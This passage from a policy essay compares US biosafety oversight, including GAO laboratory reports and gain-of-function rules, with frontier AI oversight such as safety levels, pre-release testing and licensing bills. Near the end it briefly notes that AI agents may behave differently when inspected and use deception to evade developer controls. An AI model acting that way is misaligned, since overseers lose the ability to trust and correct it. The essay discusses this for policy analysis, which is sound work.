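The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days and to revise the government's framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA within 90 days. On July 16, 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that it could not determine whether OSTP had done either, according to the political news service Legis1 (2026). The replacement research policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The DNA policy followed on November 5, about 15 months late. The executive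 order suspended the riskiest federally funded experiments in the meantime.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it resist treatment, and applies where the results could seriously harm society. If proposed research might produce such an outcome, a single independent body reviews the proposal for the whole government and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

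This is the closest the government has come to a single entity, but it reviews proposals for experiments, whereas GAO wanted an entity that would evaluate the country's laboratories. The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged and requires no count of laboratories. Its definition of life sciences research includes building BSL-3 and BSL-4 space, so its restrictions on funding work abroad could affect foreign building projects, but it does not address whether the United States itself needs another laboratory.

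Privately funded research remains the largest gap in oversight. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but a company with no such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar safeguards. The government acknowledged that stopping all dangerous work would take new legislation, and it left the question to a working group. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens might take place in the private sector, though nobody knows how much of that is high-risk.

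Some infectious disease experts think the policy already goes too far. They told *Infection Control Today* that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). The policy does allow the development of vaccines and treatments, and offers a faster review in emergencies. How much research it will stop depends on how reviewers interpret "dangerous". Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

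GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), published in February, compared American biosafety guidance with that of ten other members of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of major economies. Nine of the ten had documents comparable to at least one of ten key components of the American guidance. Australia, Canada and China also matched most of the additional American precautions for high-risk work. GAO compared only the content of the documents and did not check whether anyone enforced them. Because it used American guidance as the standard, the comparison could not reveal anything missing from that guidance. All ten components describe what an individual institution should do, such as training its staff or tracking its stocks, so a government could satisfy every one without knowing how many laboratories its country has.

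In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* still found no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program.

### Proposals for a single agency

Some biosafety specialists want Congress to replace this patchwork with one independent agency. Under the fullest proposal, the agency would take over the Select Agent Program from CDC and USDA, extend oversight to privately funded research, keep a registry of all BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and investigate accidents. It would not conduct or fund high-risk research, which would remove the conflict of interest GAO found in 2017. The precedent is in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974.

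Opponents reply that existing rules provide adequate oversight at a reasonable cost. They argue that more regulation would make research more expensive, discourage innovation and drive some work to countries with looser rules. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2009 that strict licensing could also slow research on vaccines and treatments. How strong these objections are depends on what the agency would replace. Some scientists complain mainly about having to satisfy several overlapping sets of rules, and a single regulator could reduce their burden.

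A new agency could also lack specialist knowledge. Inspectors at CDC and USDA belong to organizations whose scientists study the same pathogens, and a separate agency would have to recruit its own experts or borrow them. But the current arrangement does not guarantee expertise either. GAO found in 2017 that USDA had asked a specialist in physical security to inspect a laboratory's ventilation. GAO did not recommend a new agency, but it asked the program to assess the risks of its current structure, and HHS and USDA agreed.

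Britain has put some, but not all, oversight of these laboratories in one agency. The Health and Safety Executive, which is independent of the laboratories it regulates, now covers animal as well as human pathogens. A separate counterterrorism office handles security for the most dangerous pathogens. British officials told GAO that the country had 434 registered high-containment laboratories in July 2017, so a country can have a full count without putting every function in one agency.

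Most of the objections are to licensing and inspection, which GAO's proposed entity would not have needed to do. The Congressional Research Service judged in 2009 that a registry would improve planning but add relatively little security. That estimate is reasonable, and it is a much weaker objection than those against a new regulator.

A bill now before Congress, the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025*, nearly restates GAO's main recommendation. Introduced in the House in October 2025, it would have the National Security Advisor choose a single federal entity to carry out the evaluation and develop the standards. It adds a study of whether to build a database of the laboratories.

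The bill's sponsors were responding to a newer problem, an unlicensed laboratory storing human pathogens in Reedley, California, which officials had found largely by luck. A registry would probably not have revealed it, because people running an illegal laboratory have no reason to register. The bill therefore also requires suppliers to check the identity of anyone acquiring certain dangerous pathogens that are not on the select agent list, and to record how the buyer plans to use them.

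In February 2026, after the FBI investigated a suspected illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house, The Ripon Advance's *Kiley seeks action on stalled bill to end illegal bio labs* reported that the bill was still in committee. In March, two senators introduced a companion bill, the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

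## How the case bears on AI oversight

GAO's 2007 and 2009 reports were about laboratories, and treating them as a precedent for AI is an inference. It also differs from how AI debates usually use biosafety, which is to borrow the laboratories' precautions.

### What AI took from biosafety

The best-known AI rules borrowed from biosafety are the AI Safety Levels (ASL), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, modeled loosely on the biosafety levels and introduced in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little that a search engine did not. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act autonomously.

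In 2024 Anthropic redefined the levels to describe sets of safeguards instead of models. ASL-3 then meant tighter protection against theft of a model and against its use in making weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company can revise the policy without anyone's permission.

Like the BMBL, the levels match precautions to danger, but they are harder to assign. Biologists usually know from past infections how dangerous a pathogen is, whereas a developer has to work out what a new model can do. Both schemes also deal with one institution at a time, so neither answers GAO's question about the total.

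In the summer of 2023, Rose Hadshar reviewed biosafety standards for Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker looking for lessons for AI standards. She spent about 40 hours on the review and relied partly on anonymous interviews. She found that most American standards were voluntary, except for the Select Agent Program, and that lists of pathogens caused several problems. One expert described regulatory gaps and a lack of leadership, a complaint close to GAO's. Another said there was often little good evidence that a particular standard reduced risk.

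Others writing in 2023 wanted AI companies to copy specific practices, such as recording every incident or summarizing dangers as the BMBL does for each pathogen. One caveat in that discussion was that biologists follow precautions partly to avoid infecting themselves. AI developers face less immediate personal danger, so similar guidelines for them might have to be legally binding.

### GAO's questions applied to AI

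GAO asked 12 agencies whether they had a mission to track all high-containment laboratories and whether they knew how many there were. For AI, the evidence comes from laws, executive orders and press reports, and is weaker than an agency's account of its own duties.

The United States came close to tracking frontier AI in October 2023. An executive order by President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, along with its safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whatever they used it for. The cluster requirement would have avoided the gap GAO found in laboratory registration, which was required only of labs that held select agents.

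According to Mondaq, President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished a rule for regular reporting. The order had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) considered that act one of the more promising existing powers but thought a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

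The administration partly changed course on June 2, 2026, after new models proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), points out that the order creates no mandatory licensing.

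The NSA director therefore comes closest to having a mission to track frontier models, but depends on developers coming forward. The details of the testing framework are also secret. The White House finalized it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) said that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

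Some critics think the system is compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only, and HSF Kramer mentions reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a model. If the critics are right, the government probably sees most important American models before release. But its influence is limited to companies that want its goodwill, and a source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

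The testing can draw on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

GAO's second question, about the number, is easier for AI in one respect, because the companies can be found without a survey. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counted roughly five frontier AI companies, while CDC's register held more than a thousand laboratories. It is much harder to count the models these companies use only internally, the computing clusters, and the copies and modified versions of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The June order relies on developers to bring models forward, so it would not produce a list of clusters.

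The European Union has clearer rules for tracking models. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. Because the act applies to American companies that offer models in Europe, the EU may end up with a better public list of American frontier models than the US government has, though the list would not measure the models' combined risk.

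US state laws on frontier AI developers mainly require disclosure. DLA Piper (2026) counted three such laws by June 2026. While California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that both would require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services.

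The state laws define catastrophic risk as harm from a "single incident", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In California this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This definition would leave out many smaller harms that add up across companies. The select agent rules were similar in that they had each institution assess only its own laboratories. No published federal measure appears to task any agency with adding up the risk across developers, though the unpublished framework might.

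Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the checking.
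- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organizations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow.

Licensing would also give the government a list of released models. The SAFE AI Act would cover models that a company never releases as well, which are the closest equivalent to the unregistered laboratories in GAO's reports. The Act's limits on growth go further than GAO, which never proposed a cap on laboratories. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given the pace of AI.

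### Where the comparison holds

Supporters of AI legislation already argue that oversight lags behind the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, said the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Capitol Releases carried his statement in support of the FRONTIER Act. GAO made the argument more precisely because it could compare the number of laboratories with the number of inspectors. A comparable case for AI would need figures such as evaluators per model release. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that one proposal for mandatory checks before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

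Urgency drove growth in both cases. After the anthrax letters, officials wanted vaccines quickly, and agencies built laboratories without anyone assessing the total. AI companies are racing each other, and the administration wants to preserve the American lead. Rules have also tended to come after alarming events. Congress extended the select agent rules after the anthrax letters, and the White House acted on frontier AI after models proved able to break into software.

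Responsibility for AI oversight is also divided. The NSA director decides which models are covered, and CAISI tests models. A White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, negotiates commitments with companies, and several states have their own laws. This arrangement could still work if the agencies share what they know, because there are only a handful of developers to watch. The laboratories GAO studied were spread among hundreds of institutions, so divided responsibility made it much easier to miss a laboratory.

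A more serious similarity is that AI oversight relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose, just as CDC relied on Texas A&M to report its infected worker. In December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the task force to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could find something that a company would rather not report, but a company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

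Biology offers some evidence that voluntary rules can work. Hadshar cites Paul Berg, a leader of the early debate over recombinant DNA, who recalled that companies followed the NIH guidelines more carefully than most universities did, even though the guidelines did not bind companies. Berg thought the companies feared protests from people living near their plants. This is one participant's memory, and the incentive may be weaker for AI, since a model can cause harm far from the company that made it.

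Finally, both systems use triggers that can miss dangerous work. The select agent list left out SARS for years. The AI equivalent is a threshold of computing power. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a later model may match an earlier one's abilities while staying below the threshold. A revenue threshold has a similar weakness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A small company would not be covered even if its model were very capable.

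Testing for capabilities directly would be better in principle, and the June order does this. But it focuses on cyber capabilities, and a test designed for one danger can miss another. Secret tests also leave developers unsure whether the rules apply to them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know when to expect a review.

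Any trigger for oversight can also burden the people working on defenses. Hadshar quotes a paradox that two scientists, Casadevall and Relman, described in 2010: a pathogen with no treatment is more likely to be put on the select agent list, but the list's rules may discourage research into treatments. Restrictions on AI models that are good at finding software flaws could likewise slow down the people trying to fix those flaws.

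### Where it breaks down

The government paid for much of the laboratory growth. It could have asked whether another laboratory was necessary before funding it, and it could make safety rules a condition of its grants. Private money pays for most frontier AI, so the government has no similar control over how much companies build, though it has some influence because it is a customer and companies want to stay on good terms with it. GAO's central recommendation, a regular assessment of how much capacity the nation needs, therefore has no obvious AI counterpart unless the government is willing to tell private companies how much to build.

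Laboratories also stay where they are built, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Pathogens multiply too, which narrows this difference. The closest AI equivalent of a laboratory is a computing cluster, which is large, fixed in place and fairly easy to count, so a register of clusters could work much like a register of laboratories. It would be of little use against an already published model, because people could run copies on many smaller machines. Axios reported that the White House framework expressly leaves published open models unrestricted.

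A more important difference is that the laboratory expansion raised the number of sites, while AI progress may raise the risk at each one. GAO counted sites and had no evidence that each laboratory was becoming more dangerous. The worry about AI is that a few companies keep producing more capable models. The chance of at least one serious accident a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of sites and *p* is the chance of an accident at each. As an invented example, if there are five developers and *p* rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one accident rises from about 0.5% to 4.9%, but counting developers would not reveal the increase.

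A count, which was GAO's main warning sign, would reveal little about AI. A developer that tests its own models well could notice its risk rising, whereas each laboratory in GAO's case could truthfully report that nothing had changed. The main problem for AI is whether those tests are accurate and whether the company acts on the results. GAO's work on independence and inspections is more relevant to that problem than its work on counting laboratories.

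AI agents also differ from pathogens because they can pursue goals and behave differently when inspected. An agent can pursue a goal in ways its developer did not intend, and some state laws already count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. In this respect, an AI agent is more like a rogue laboratory worker, who has access and skill and can hide what he is doing. GAO's findings offer little help here, because better inventories cannot stop such a person.

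Critics of the comparison argue more broadly that the two kinds of risk differ too much for one to guide the other. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which doctors understand increasingly well. AI could cause harm through computer systems, infrastructure, markets and politics, few of which were designed to withstand it. A treaty bans biological weapons and a large public health system responds to outbreaks, while most defenses against AI are new or untested. Biologists also work under established safety standards and know where to report an outbreak.

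The point about the many ways AI could cause harm is convincing. The point about standards is weaker than it was a few years ago, because California now has an office that receives reports of AI incidents. That point also makes biological oversight sound more orderly than GAO found it to be. The critics accept that comparison can be useful for analysis and that a method from one field may work in the other, but they object to assuming in advance that it will.

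### The record since 2001

Skeptics of tighter oversight can point out that the government largely ignored GAO's main recommendation, and that no known accident at an American high-containment laboratory has caused an epidemic in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. This record is evidence against the most pessimistic estimates. Under the invented numbers used earlier, 1,362 laboratories had a 13% chance of a serious accident each year. If a catastrophe were that likely, the chance of 25 years without one would be about 3%.

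But a small risk could have produced the same record as a negligible one. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% each year, there would still be a 78% chance of having none in 25 years. Many people would consider 1% a year far too high for an epidemic that could kill millions. The record also doesn't show what would have happened without oversight, since CDC and USDA were inspecting the laboratories that held the most dangerous pathogens.

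The record for AI is much shorter. ChatGPT, which made chatbots popular, came out in November 2022. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 40% a year, there would be about a 13% chance of four years passing without one. Models have also changed so much since then that safe years with the early ones are weak evidence about the ones companies are building now.
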